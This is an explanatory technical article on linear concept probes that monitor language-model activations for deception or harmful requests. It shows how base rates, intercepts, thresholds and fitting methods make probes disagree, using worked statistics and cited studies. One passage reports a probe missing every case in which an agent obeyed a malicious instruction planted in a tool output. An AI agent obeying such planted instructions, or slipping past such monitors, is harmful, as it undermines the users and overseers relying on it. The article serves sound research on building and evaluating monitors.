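# Telling differences in base rate from differences in meaning in AI concept probes

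## What a concept probe is and what its score depends on

A concept probe is a small classifier that detects a concept, such as deception, fear or harmful intent, in the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes a text. Researchers train a probe on labelled texts and then run it on new ones. Probes are attractive as monitors because the language model computes those numbers anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes did about as well as a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed the probes now used in user-facing versions of Gemini.

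Two probes for the same concept can give different results on the same texts. Suppose two "deception" probes, A and B, score the same 100 texts, and A flags 30 while B flags 10. Suppose also that both rank the texts in the same order, from highest score to lowest. B's 10 are then the top 10 on A's list, and the probes differ only in how far down the list they flag. Adding the right constant to all of B's scores would make B flag the same 30 texts as A. A gap like this would arise if A had learned from a collection in which deception was common and B from one in which it was rare.

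A third probe, C, flags ten texts, as B does, but only three of them are among A's thirty. If all of C's scores are raised by the same amount until it also flags thirty, eleven of those texts are on A's list, while two random picks of thirty would share nine on average. Adding a constant to C's scores cannot make it match A, because the two probes rank the texts differently. The counts are 30 against 10 whether A is compared with B or with C, so they cannot be used to tell the two cases apart. Even if all ten of C's texts were among A's thirty, they could rank 21st to 30th on A's list, so the whole ranking has to be compared.

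Both situations occur in practice. The closest real match to A and B comes from fine-tuned classifiers, not probes. Fine-tuning changes the language model itself, which a probe leaves frozen. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, trained one model with a separate output for each of three emotion datasets. On the same 2,765 social media texts, one "fear" output flagged 70.8% and another 7.6%, yet their rank correlation was 0.90 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Two "surprise" outputs had a rank correlation of only 0.33 on those texts.

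In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained sixteen probes on the model Gemma 2 9B, each for one type of deception, so a researcher could have labelled any of them "deception". The scores of six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, correlated with one another at 0.84 or more. Correlations within two other groups were much lower, at about 0.53 and 0.59, and the "counterfeit" probe belonged to no group.

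### From activations to a score

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, called the activation and written h. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Tsatsos (2026) probed in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, h contains 4,096 numbers. A probe usually needs one vector per text, so researchers have to choose which tokens to include. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of each prompt. Natarajan and colleagues averaged over the model's response but left out its last five tokens, to keep information about whether the statement turned out true out of the probe's input.

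Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the word "probes" for linear classifiers attached to every layer of an image model, and compared them to thermometers, which take a reading without changing what they measure. Belinkov cautions that a successful probe shows that the activations carry some information, but not whether the model uses it.

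A probe learns everything about its concept from labelled examples. The number of examples varies widely. Tsatsos used 450 prompts, while the lie detectors in *Telling FIBS* (2026) drew on a collection of 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether they contain knowing falsehoods. What the examples have in common besides the concept matters at least as much as how many there are. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight linear probes for truth, lies and deception that differ mainly in their training data. In each of its three tests, truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, for example, the correct answer to 7 + 6 breaks a formatting instruction and a wrong answer follows it. Every probe failed at least one test.

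A linear probe turns the activation into a score:

s = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The dot product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. For example, if h had three numbers instead of 4,096, an activation of (2, 1, 0.5) with weights of (1, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5 would give a score of 2 + 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1. In a logistic probe, the score is the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), so the probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 1 means a probability of 0.73.

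The weight vector w, called the direction, determines the ranking: texts with a larger w·h rank higher. The intercept b shifts every score by the same amount, so it cannot change the ranking. In a trained logistic probe, b also reflects the base rate, which is the share of positives in the training data. The probe flags every text whose score s is above a threshold t. In the invented case, A and B can share the same w and differ in b, while C needs a different w.

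Since s > t is the same condition as w·h > t − b, only the gap between threshold and intercept affects which texts a probe flags. Raising b by one and lowering t by one have the same effect on the flags. They have different effects on the probabilities, which depend on b and not on t. (The length of w matters for the probabilities too: doubling all the weights keeps the ranking but pushes the scores further apart.)

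The default threshold is usually t = 0, where the estimated probability is one half. Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold on separate validation data by minimising a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms for ordinary requests. Two teams running the same probe could therefore flag very different shares of texts because one gives false alarms more weight, even if the base rate and the meaning of the concept are the same for both.

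*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) both subtract the mean activation m from their data and use probes without an intercept term b. The subtraction still introduces an intercept of −w·m, because w·(h − m) = w·h − w·m. Its size depends on which texts went into the mean and how many of them were positive.

### Three ways to find a direction

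Logistic regression is the most common method. It chooses w and b together to make the observed labels as probable as possible under the formula above, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Its output is already a probability and needs no conversion.

The difference of class means is the mean activation of the positives minus the mean activation of the negatives, w = μ₁ − μ₀, and needs no fitting. It gives a direction but no intercept, so the user has to supply a threshold. The scale of the scores is also arbitrary, so getting probabilities takes a further step such as Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) applies Platt scaling to the support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes and also doesn't produce probabilities.

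The Fisher discriminant corrects the mean difference for how widely the examples of each class scatter. Its direction is w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes, so noisy coordinates get less weight. Suppose the class means lie 2 apart on each of two coordinates, and the examples of each class have a standard deviation of 1 on the first coordinate and 3 on the second, with no correlation between them. The mean difference weights the coordinates equally, while the Fisher direction weights the first nine times as heavily as the second.

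For bell-shaped scores, a random positive outscores a random negative with probability Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the two average scores divided by the spread within a class, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) uses this textbook formula. In this example, this probability is 0.81 for the mean difference and 0.93 for the Fisher direction.

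With thousands of coordinates and fewer texts than that, Σ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, make it invertible by adding a constant λ to the diagonal of Σ. A small λ keeps most of the correction for scatter, and a very large one gives the plain mean difference. They tested the whole range of λ on truthfulness and sentiment in three models. With λ set near the average variance within a class, the probe ordered a random pair of new texts correctly with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference.

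Logistic and Fisher directions are usually close. In theory they coincide when both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. Ying and colleagues found the two nearly interchangeable on real activations, but not interchangeable with the mean difference. Two probes trained on identical labels can therefore rank new texts differently because one team fitted a logistic regression and the other subtracted the class means. This fitting difference should be ruled out before a disagreement in ranking is attributed to the concept.

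A direction can also be used to change a model's behaviour. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the "concept activation vector". A linear classifier is trained to separate examples of a concept, such as striped things, from random images, and the concept activation vector is the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary. This is the w of a linear probe. Kim and colleagues used it to measure how sensitive an image model's predictions were to the concept. Steering adds a multiple of such a vector to h while the model is running, to push its output towards the concept. It does not use the intercept or the threshold.

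The vector that detects a concept best is often not the best one for steering the model. Marks and Tegmark took directions learned from statements about cities and used them to push LLaMA-2-13B toward treating false statements as true. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full success), the mean difference direction scored 0.77 and the logistic direction 0.13, although the two classified the test statements about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, their steering scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

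Sadeghi and Becker compared steering directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best probe's direction moved the model's answers only 21% to 64% as far as the mean difference did. For sentiment, it moved them about as far. How well a direction works as a probe is therefore weak evidence of how well it steers, and vice versa.

### Ranking, calibration and the Brier score

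A probe's score depends on which of its jobs we measure. The table shows invented probabilities that probes built like A, B and C above might assign to five texts, two deceptive and three honest.

| | Label | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | deceptive | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Text 2 | deceptive | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Text 3 | honest | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Text 4 | honest | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
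| Text 5 | honest | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average probability | 0.40 deceptive | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Brier score | | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Brier score after the best order-keeping correction | | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, with a tie counting as half. Two deceptive and three honest texts make six pairs of one deceptive and one honest text. Probes A and B order all six pairs correctly, so each has an AUROC of 1. Probe C orders four correctly, so its AUROC is 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5. The base rate doesn't affect AUROC, so all three values would stay the same if the dataset contained a hundred copies of each honest text. The intercept doesn't affect AUROC either, because it never changes the order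 of the scores.

This insensitivity makes AUROC useful for comparing directions but a poor guide to decisions. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested whether a probe could predict if an AI agent would carry out a malicious instruction planted in a tool output it had just read. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold fixed in advance to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. This is partly because AUROC measured how well the probe ranked single attempts, while the 5% limit applied to cases of ten attempts each. A 5% false-alarm rate per attempt grows to 40% over ten independent attempts. The threshold therefore has to be very high, in a range that contributes little to AUROC. The sample was also small, with fewer than the 40 positive cases Gao had set as the minimum for a firm verdict.

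A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 should be positive. Five texts are too few to check this at each probability level, but A's average of 0.77 is too high, since only 40% of the texts are deceptive. At a threshold of 0.5, A flags four texts, two of which are honest. Subtracting 2.77 from A's scores on the log-odds scale gives B's scores. C has the same average as B and flags the same number of texts, so it would pass a check that looked only at totals.

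The Brier score depends on both ranking and calibration. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. Lower is better. Despite its perfect ranking, A scores 0.25, slightly worse than the 0.24 from always predicting the base rate of 0.40.

Splitting the Brier score shows where the error comes from, as Öhman and Koufakou do for their emotion classifiers. The score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus 0.24, which is the score of the constant guess. Miscalibration is how much the score falls when the probabilities are replaced with the best-fitting values that keep the probe's order (ties allowed). For A the score falls from 0.25 to zero, so all of its error was miscalibration. For C the best correction gives 1 for text 1, 0 for text 5 and one third for the three in between, because text 2 may not move above texts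 3 and 4. This leaves a score of 0.13, and only a different direction would remove that error.

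## What changes in a probe when only the base rate changes

Probes A and B could differ only because deception was more common in one training collection than in the other. Statisticians call such a difference label shift, or prior probability shift. If p describes one population of texts and q another, and y is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the rest, label shift means that

q(h | y) = p(h | y) for both values of y, while q(y) ≠ p(y).

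In other words, deceptive texts produce the same distribution of activations in both populations, and so do honest texts. Only their proportions differ.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) give a medical example in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. A classifier learns to recognise pneumonia from chest X-rays when 0.1% of patients have it, and for months it flags about 0.1% of patients. Then in January it flags 5%. If an outbreak is the cause, there are more infected lungs, but they look the same as before. The usual alternative is covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the probability of the label given the input stays the same. That assumption fails in an outbreak, because a patient with a given cough is now more likely to have pneumonia.

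Lipton and colleagues consider label shift a reasonable assumption when the label causes the observation, as a disease causes symptoms. A deception dataset fits this pattern if researchers first instruct a model to lie or to be honest and then record what it writes. It fits less well if annotators read existing texts and decide which are deceptive, because the label then depends on the text.

### A new base rate adds a constant to every score

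Let π be the base rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a text with activation h has the concept is

p(y=1 | h) = π · p(h | y=1) / p(h),

and the probability that it doesn't is (1−π) · p(h | y=0) / p(h). Dividing one by the other cancels p(h), and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of the concept = log [p(h | y=1) / p(h | y=0)] + log [π / (1−π)]

The log likelihood ratio, log [p(h | y=1) / p(h | y=0)], measures how much more common the activation is among positives than among negatives. It varies from text to text but does not depend on the base rate. The log-odds of the base rate, log [π / (1−π)], are the same for every text. If the base rate changes from π to π′ and nothing else changes, the log-odds of every text therefore move by the same amount:

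c = log [π′ / (1−π′)] − log [π / (1−π)]

A text that a calibrated probe scores at 0.80 when half of all texts are deceptive has log-odds of log 4 = 1.39. If the base rate falls to 5%, the log-odds shift by c = log(5/95) − log 1 = −2.94, to −1.56, and the probability falls to 0.17.

Suppose 4% of deceptive texts and 1% of honest texts have an activation similar to a given one. Among 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 honest texts, 40 deceptive and 10 honest texts have such an activation, so 80% of the texts with it are deceptive. Among 100 deceptive and 1,900 honest texts, 4 deceptive and 19 honest texts have it, so about 17% of the texts with it are deceptive.

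A change in base rate shifts every text's log-odds by the same amount, but the shift in probability depends on the text's starting probability. For example, the same change in base rate takes one text from 0.50 to 0.05, another from 0.95 to 0.50, and a third from 0.99 to 0.84.

The formula also gives the difference in base rates needed to explain a given gap between scores. Probe A's scores exceeded B's by 2.77, which is log 16. If 40% of B's training texts were deceptive, 91% of A's would have to be. A gap that implied an impossible or plainly wrong base rate would need another explanation.

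Öhman and Koufakou tried this correction on their fine-tuned emotion classifiers. They paired outputs with the same name, making 30 pairings, and computed c for each from the share of positive labels in the two training sets. Adding c cut the average difference between the two probabilities for the same text from 0.193 to 0.096, and it helped in 26 of the 30 pairings. A constant fitted to the scores reduced the difference to 0.076, so training base rates account for much of the gap but not all of what a constant can remove.

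A constant gap also doesn't prove label shift, as Öhman and Koufakou point out. Suppose the chance that an annotator calls a text fearful rises along a logistic curve with the strength of the fear in it. A more lenient annotator has the same curve moved sideways, which also adds a constant to every log-odds. The two annotators differ in what they count as fear, yet their labels would produce the same kind of gap as a difference in base rate.

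### Training on a sample chosen by class

Deceptive or harmful texts are scarce in ordinary traffic, so researchers often collect about as many positives as negatives for training. Epidemiologists do the same with rare diseases in case-control sampling, where they recruit people who have the disease (cases) and a similar number who don't (controls). If the selection within each class is random, only the base rate changes, which is label shift by construction.

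Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, derive the effect of subsampling from the probabilities of keeping a positive, a(1), and a negative, a(0). For every input, the log-odds of a positive are higher in the sample than in the full population by c = log [a(1)/a(0)]. Suppose 1,000 of a million logged conversations are deceptive, and a team trains a probe on all of these plus 1,000 random honest ones. Then c = log 999 = 6.9, and a conversation that the probe scores at 0.80 has only a 0.4% probability of being deceptive in the full population.

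The effect on a linear probe depends on whether the true log-odds are a linear function of the activation, w·h + b. If they are, the logistic regression is correctly specified, and the log-odds in the sample are w·h + b + c, which has the same slopes w and a different intercept. With enough data, a fit to the balanced sample therefore arrives at the same direction as a fit to the whole population, and subtracting c from its intercept makes it valid for the population. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, credits this result to Prentice and Pyke (1979) and adds that Kagan showed in 2001 that the logistic curve is the only one with this property.

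The team has to know its sampling rates to make the correction. Shi, Zheng and Yu (2024) explain in *Deep non-parametric logistic model with case-control data and external summary information* that a case-control sample alone is not enough to determine the population's intercept or base rate, because the researchers chose how many of each class to collect. Shi, Zheng and Yu also replace w·h with an arbitrary smooth function, and the shift is still constant, so the result applies to non-linear probes too. In their simulations, the true base rates ranged from 19% to 35%, and neural networks trained on balanced samples recovered the shape of the true curve but missed its height by a constant.

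### What stays fixed and what moves

Now suppose a finished probe, with its weights and threshold frozen, runs on a population with a new base rate. Whether it flags a text depends on the activation alone. If deceptive texts have the same distribution of activations as before, the same share of them exceeds the threshold, and likewise for honest texts. Lipton and colleagues prove this for any fixed classifier. Label shift therefore leaves the following unchanged:

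- the order in which the probe ranks any given set of texts
- the distribution of its scores among positives, and separately among negatives
- its true positive rate (the share of positives it flags) and its false positive rate (the share of negatives it flags) at any fixed threshold
- its AUROC

The best possible ranking stays the same too, because it follows the likelihood ratio. These quantities do change:

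- the share of all texts that the probe flags
- precision, which is the share of flagged texts that are positive, along with accuracy and other measures that mix the two classes
- the correct probability for a given score
- the threshold that gives the best trade-off between misses and false alarms

Precision usually changes most visibly. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) describes a hypothetical defence against deepfake fraud that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of legitimate interactions. The table applies the same two rates to 100,000 texts. Its 1% and 0.1% rows match the paper's figures, and the other two are calculated the same way.

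| Base rate | Positives | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |

The detector is equally good in every row, and its AUROC would be the same. Yet almost every alarm is correct at a base rate of 50%, while eleven out of twelve are false at 0.1%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, falls from 0.94 to 0.15. Accuracy is still about 99% in the bottom row, but a detector that flagged nothing would score 99.9% there.

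By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged text is positive, which determine precision, are the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, times the odds of the base rate. In the table the ratio of the two rates is 90, so at a 1% base rate the odds are 90/99. Once positives are rare, each tenfold fall in the base rate requires a nearly tenfold cut in the false positive rate to keep precision the same. Ho and colleagues find that at a 0.1% base rate, the defence must cut the share of legitimate interactions it interrupts from 1% to 0.1% to bring precision back to 47.4%.

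The base-rate factor is the same for all detectors, so it cannot change which of them has the highest precision at its chosen threshold. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) confirmed this in *HALLMARK* for tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. The tools were mostly prompted language models, and none was a probe. Their order by precision barely changed as the assumed share of invented references rose from 1% to 5%. At 2%, the best independent tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of about 16%, catching 48% of invented references and flagging 5% of genuine ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of invented references but also flagged 70% of genuine ones, which works out to a precision below 3%.

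The best threshold moves by the same constant as the log-odds, in the opposite direction. If misses and false alarms cost the same, the best policy is to flag every text that is more likely positive than not. For a probe calibrated at a base rate of 50%, that means a score above 0. When the base rate drops to 5%, the threshold has to rise to 2.94, which corresponds to 0.95 on the probe's old probability scale. A team that left it at 0 would flag texts with a 5% chance of being deceptive. (Setting the new threshold requires the new base rate, which under label shift a team can estimate from unlabelled texts.)

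### What a change in AUROC rules out

AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate. So if a frozen probe's AUROC on labelled texts differs between two populations by more than sampling error, the populations differ in something besides the base rate.

Sampling error can be large when positives are rare. With 1,000 texts and a true AUROC of 0.90, the standard error, by a standard approximation, is 0.01 if half the texts are positive and 0.065 if only ten are. A drop from 0.90 to 0.80 would be overwhelming evidence against pure label shift in the balanced sample, but could easily be chance in the sample with ten positives.

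AUROC can change even when the concept has not. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) considers an auditor who uses a linear probe to check a language model for gender stereotypes. On a realistic corpus, in which about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute, the probe has an AUROC of 0.70. On a hundred sentences with sparser cues, its AUROC is 0.55, indistinguishable from guessing. The model and the concept are the same in both cases, but the number of inputs and how many of them carry any evidence differ.

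Suppose only 30% of the texts in each class contain any evidence of their class, and a probe separates those perfectly but gives all the others the same intermediate score. Its AUROC is 0.755. If the share with evidence falls to 10%, the AUROC falls to 0.595, even though the probe still separates the texts with evidence perfectly. This isn't label shift, because the class-conditional distributions have changed, but the definition of the concept is the same.

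The test also can't confirm label shift, because the AUROC can stay the same when the scores within each class change. Suppose the scores are normally distributed within each class with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for honest texts and 2 for deceptive ones, and the threshold is 1. The probe catches 84% of deceptive texts and flags 16% of honest ones. Then a new chat format adds the same vector to every activation, which raises every score by 1. The ranking is intact and the AUROC remains 0.92, but the probe now flags half of the honest texts. Comparing false positive rates at the fixed threshold would reveal this change.

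Real probes show this pattern. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) covers medical questions in four registers, including textbook and colloquial language. A threshold tuned on one register did not carry over to another, even where AUROC did. One threshold was chosen to maximise Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Label shift does not change either rate at any threshold, so it cannot change which threshold maximises J. If that threshold fails in a new register by more than sampling error can explain, the scores have shifted within the classes.

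Tsatsos, whose probes detect harmful requests, also found that a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. A benign class with many such prompts has a different distribution of activations from one made up of everyday questions. In practice, the benign class often changes along with the base rate, because a team that looks for more difficult traffic finds different negatives as well as more positives.

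### How the base rate can rotate a fitted direction

So far the probe's weights have stayed frozen. When two teams each train their own probe, a difference in the base rates of their training data can change the direction as well as the intercept, even if the concept's meaning and both class-conditional distributions are the same for both teams.

The Fisher discriminant makes this easy to see. The within-class covariance Σ in its formula is an average weighted by class size, which Sadeghi and Becker write as

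Σ = (1−π)Σ₀ + πΣ₁.

Here Σ₀ is the covariance among negatives and Σ₁ is the covariance among positives. If the two are equal, π drops out. If they differ, a higher base rate gives Σ₁ more weight.

Fithian and Hastie show the size of the effect with a two-coordinate example. The negatives centre on (0, 0) with a variance of 1 on each coordinate. The positives centre on (1.5, 1.5) with variances of 0.3 and 5. The table gives the Fisher direction and its AUROC at three training base rates.

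| Training base rate | Variances in Σ | Weights | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 and 1.04 | 1.51 and 1.44 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.93 and 1.40 | 1.61 and 1.07 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.65 and 3.00 | 2.31 and 0.50 | 0.93 |

At a 1% base rate, the probe weights the two coordinates almost equally. At 50%, it relies mainly on the first because the positives are so scattered on the second. The two probe directions are 31° apart, and their scores correlate at only 0.85 among the negatives. Adding a constant to one probe's scores would therefore not reproduce the other's, even though both probes were trained to detect the same concept in the same kinds of text. The AUROC test does not apply here because it compares one frozen probe on two populations, and these are two probes.

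When both classes are normally distributed, a linear probe reaches its highest possible AUROC when the two covariances are weighted equally, whatever the base rate of the test texts. *Matrix sketching for supervised classification with imbalanced classes* (2019) reviews this theory. Xue and Hall (2014) proved that balancing the training data can often raise AUROC for such classes, but only slightly if their covariances are similar. For classes with other distributions, balancing may not raise AUROC.

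Logistic regression has the same weakness when the log-odds don't follow a straight line. Fithian and Hastie illustrate this with a fictitious disease. Half the population eats oatmeal, and 10% has a family history of the disease. For people with a family history, oatmeal raises the log-odds of disease from −4 to −1. For everyone else, it lowers them from −5 to −10. A logistic regression with one weight for oatmeal and one for family history cannot represent both effects, so its oatmeal weight is a compromise between them.

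In the full population, that compromise gives oatmeal a weight of +1.4. In a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, the weight is −0.83. The disease and the effect of oatmeal are unchanged, and balancing the sample only adds 3.8 to the log-odds of each of the four groups. The sign flips because logistic regression fits probabilities, which respond most to the weights when they are close to one half. In the full population, only people with a family history have a noticeable risk, so they dominate the fit, whereas in the balanced sample people without a family history also affect it. A probe would behave the same way if some coordinate of the activation indicated deception in role-play and honesty elsewhere.

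*When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?*, a theoretical paper from 2026, makes the same distinction for rankings in general. If the model can represent the true log-odds, ordinary training already optimizes for the best ranking, and changing the class balance can at most reduce noise. If it can't, changing the balance leads to a different ranking, which may be better or worse. The log-odds are unlikely to be exactly linear across thousands of coordinates for a concept as varied as deception, so a probe's ranking will probably depend somewhat on the training base rate.

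Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, keeps the positives fixed and adds ever more negatives, so that positives become extremely rare. The intercept falls without bound, by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in negatives, but the slopes usually converge. For normally distributed negatives, they approach Σ₀⁻¹(x̄ − μ₀), where x̄ is the average of the positives and μ₀ and Σ₀ are the mean and covariance of the negatives, so the scatter of the positives no longer affects the slopes.

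Owen checked this on 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active. Replacing all 608 with a single point at their average moved the intercept from −3.7 to −10.1 but changed the slopes by much less than their sampling uncertainty. A deception probe trained on very rare positives would similarly depend on the average deceptive text, regardless of whether the deceptive texts form one cluster or several.

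Regularisation also makes the direction depend on the base rate. Fitting the probe trades off the penalty on large weights against the evidence in the data, and a text contributes the most evidence when its predicted probability is near one half. If the concept is hard to detect, 1,000 texts at a base rate of 1% constrain the weights about 25 times less than 1,000 texts at 50%. The same penalty is effectively about 25 times as strong at the lower base rate, and it pulls the direction towards the plain difference of class means.

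A probe with no penalty has a different problem. Sadeghi and Becker note that when there are fewer texts than coordinates and a boundary separates the classes perfectly, the direction of a logistic probe approaches the one with the widest margin as the penalty shrinks to zero. That direction depends only on the texts nearest the boundary, so copying every honest text a hundred times would not change it, but drawing a different set of texts to reach a new base rate could.

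Having few positives also makes a probe's direction noisy. The difference of class means does not involve π, so label shift would not change it with unlimited data, but with limited data it can still vary a lot. Suppose the class means are 2 apart, there are 100 independent coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, and two teams separately draw 1,000 texts each from the same population. The two teams' directions will typically be about 25° apart if half the texts are positive, and about 74° apart if only ten are. Two probes could therefore have very different directions even with the same meaning, method and base rate.

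There is little direct evidence on activation probes, but one comparison suggests that changing the base rate can have little effect on overall performance. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) includes linear safety probes trained on heavily imbalanced data, with and without class-balancing weights. Within the same model, balancing raised AUROC by 0.4 points on BeaverTails and lowered it by 0.2 on Toxic-chat. When the probes were transferred to other models, balancing lowered AUROC by 2.1 and 0.9 points. AUROC can stay level even if individual texts change rank, so comparing the weighted and unweighted probes' rankings text by text would be a stricter check.

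The angle between two directions is a poor measure of disagreement anyway, because activations vary far more along some directions than along others. Tsatsos found that the direction for harmful requests rotated by up to 35° between a base model and its successors, while the base model's probe kept a similar AUROC on them. (Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects the angle for this uneven variation.)

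A team whose probe disagrees with another should therefore retrain both with the same class ratio, the same number of positives and the same penalty. If only the sampling by class differs, the team can instead weight each text by the inverse of its chance of selection, as Fithian and Hastie describe. This recovers the direction for the original population but adds noise. Retraining each probe on several random draws shows how much disagreement noise alone produces. Only disagreement beyond that level needs to be explained by differences in the texts or in the meaning of the labels.

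## What it takes for a concept's meaning to stay the same

Before two teams attribute a disagreement to a difference in meaning, they need a way to test whether their labels mean the same thing. Two conditional probabilities seem to be possible tests. The first is p(h | y), the distribution of activations among texts with the concept and among texts without it. The second is p(y | h), the probability that a text with a given activation has the concept.

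Label shift keeps p(h | y) fixed. Covariate shift keeps p(y | h) fixed while the mix of inputs changes:

q(y | h) = p(y | h) for every h, while q(h) ≠ p(h).

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) gives the example of a program that tracks opinions about a politician on Twitter. When the site starts to allow longer tweets, long tweets become more common, but a tweet's length doesn't affect how likely it is to be favourable.

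Many authors equate the concept with p(y | h). Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, notes that this probability is sometimes called "concept". Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, defines concept shift as a change in p(y | h) while the inputs stay the same. The table gives González and colleagues' definitions, which require p(h | y) to change under covariate shift so that no case counts as both covariate and label shift.

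| | Mix of inputs | Base rate | Activations within each class | Label given the activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | changes | changes | same | changes |
| Covariate shift | changes | may change | change | same |
| Concept shift | same | changes | change | changes |

The last column is a problem because p(y | h) can change while the concept's meaning stays the same. When the base rate of deception fell from 50% to 5% in the earlier example, the probability for one text fell from 0.80 to 0.17, although what counted as deception had not changed. Similarly, an outbreak of pneumonia makes the disease more likely given the same symptoms, but it doesn't change what "pneumonia" means.

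Under González and colleagues' definition of label shift, p(y | h) changes, but in an example about handwritten digits they write that it stays the same because the relation between digits and labels has not changed. The two statements are compatible if a 0 never looks like a 1, since all the probabilities are then 0 or 1 and a new base rate cannot change them. The base rate matters only for ambiguous activations, but those are also the ones on which two probes are most likely to disagree.

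A probability of one half can also have several causes. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) study data in which annotators choose the better of two answers. They prove that an even split fits three situations equally well: every annotator chooses at random, two camps hold firm and opposite views, or annotators have no preference but must choose anyway. "Better" is unlikely to mean the same thing in all three.

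The other candidate, p(h | y), also fails. In an earlier example, a new chat format shifted every activation, which changed p(h | y) without changing the concept.

A better definition starts from the whole case the annotator judges, x, which includes the text, who wrote it and what the writer knew. The concept's meaning stays the same if the rule f that assigns a label to x stays the same. An activation captures only part of x, so two cases with the same activation can have different labels. A new population can contain a different mix of cases while f stays the same. Twice as many deceptive cases of every kind would be label shift, while twice as many cases with certain activations, whatever their labels, would be covariate shift.

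Michel's example of toxic language shows why x needs to include the context as well as the text. Some speakers use words like "queer" as insults, while others have reclaimed them. A sentence with such a word can therefore be more likely to be toxic on one forum than on another, even if everybody agrees about who is insulting whom. Michel classifies this as concept shift because some context is unknown. If x includes the speaker, the rule is the same on both forums and only the mix of speakers differs.

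### Four ways in which two probes can be related

Researchers cannot observe f directly, so they compare the outputs of probes. Öhman and Koufakou set out four levels of agreement between two sets of predictions. Here ℓ_A and ℓ_B are the log-odds that probes A and B assign to the same text, and p_A and p_B are the corresponding probabilities.

1. The scores differ by a constant: ℓ_B = ℓ_A + c.
2. They differ by a constant and a positive slope: ℓ_B = a·ℓ_A + c, with a > 0.
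3. Some increasing curve g connects them: p_B = g(p_A).
4. No increasing curve connects them, because the probes order the texts differently. This is ordering divergence.

The table gives invented log-odds for five texts.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Text 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | −6 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| B, constant of −1 | −7 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| B, slope of 0.5 and constant of −1 | −4 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
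| B, increasing curve | −2.2 | −1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| B, different order | −2 | −4 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

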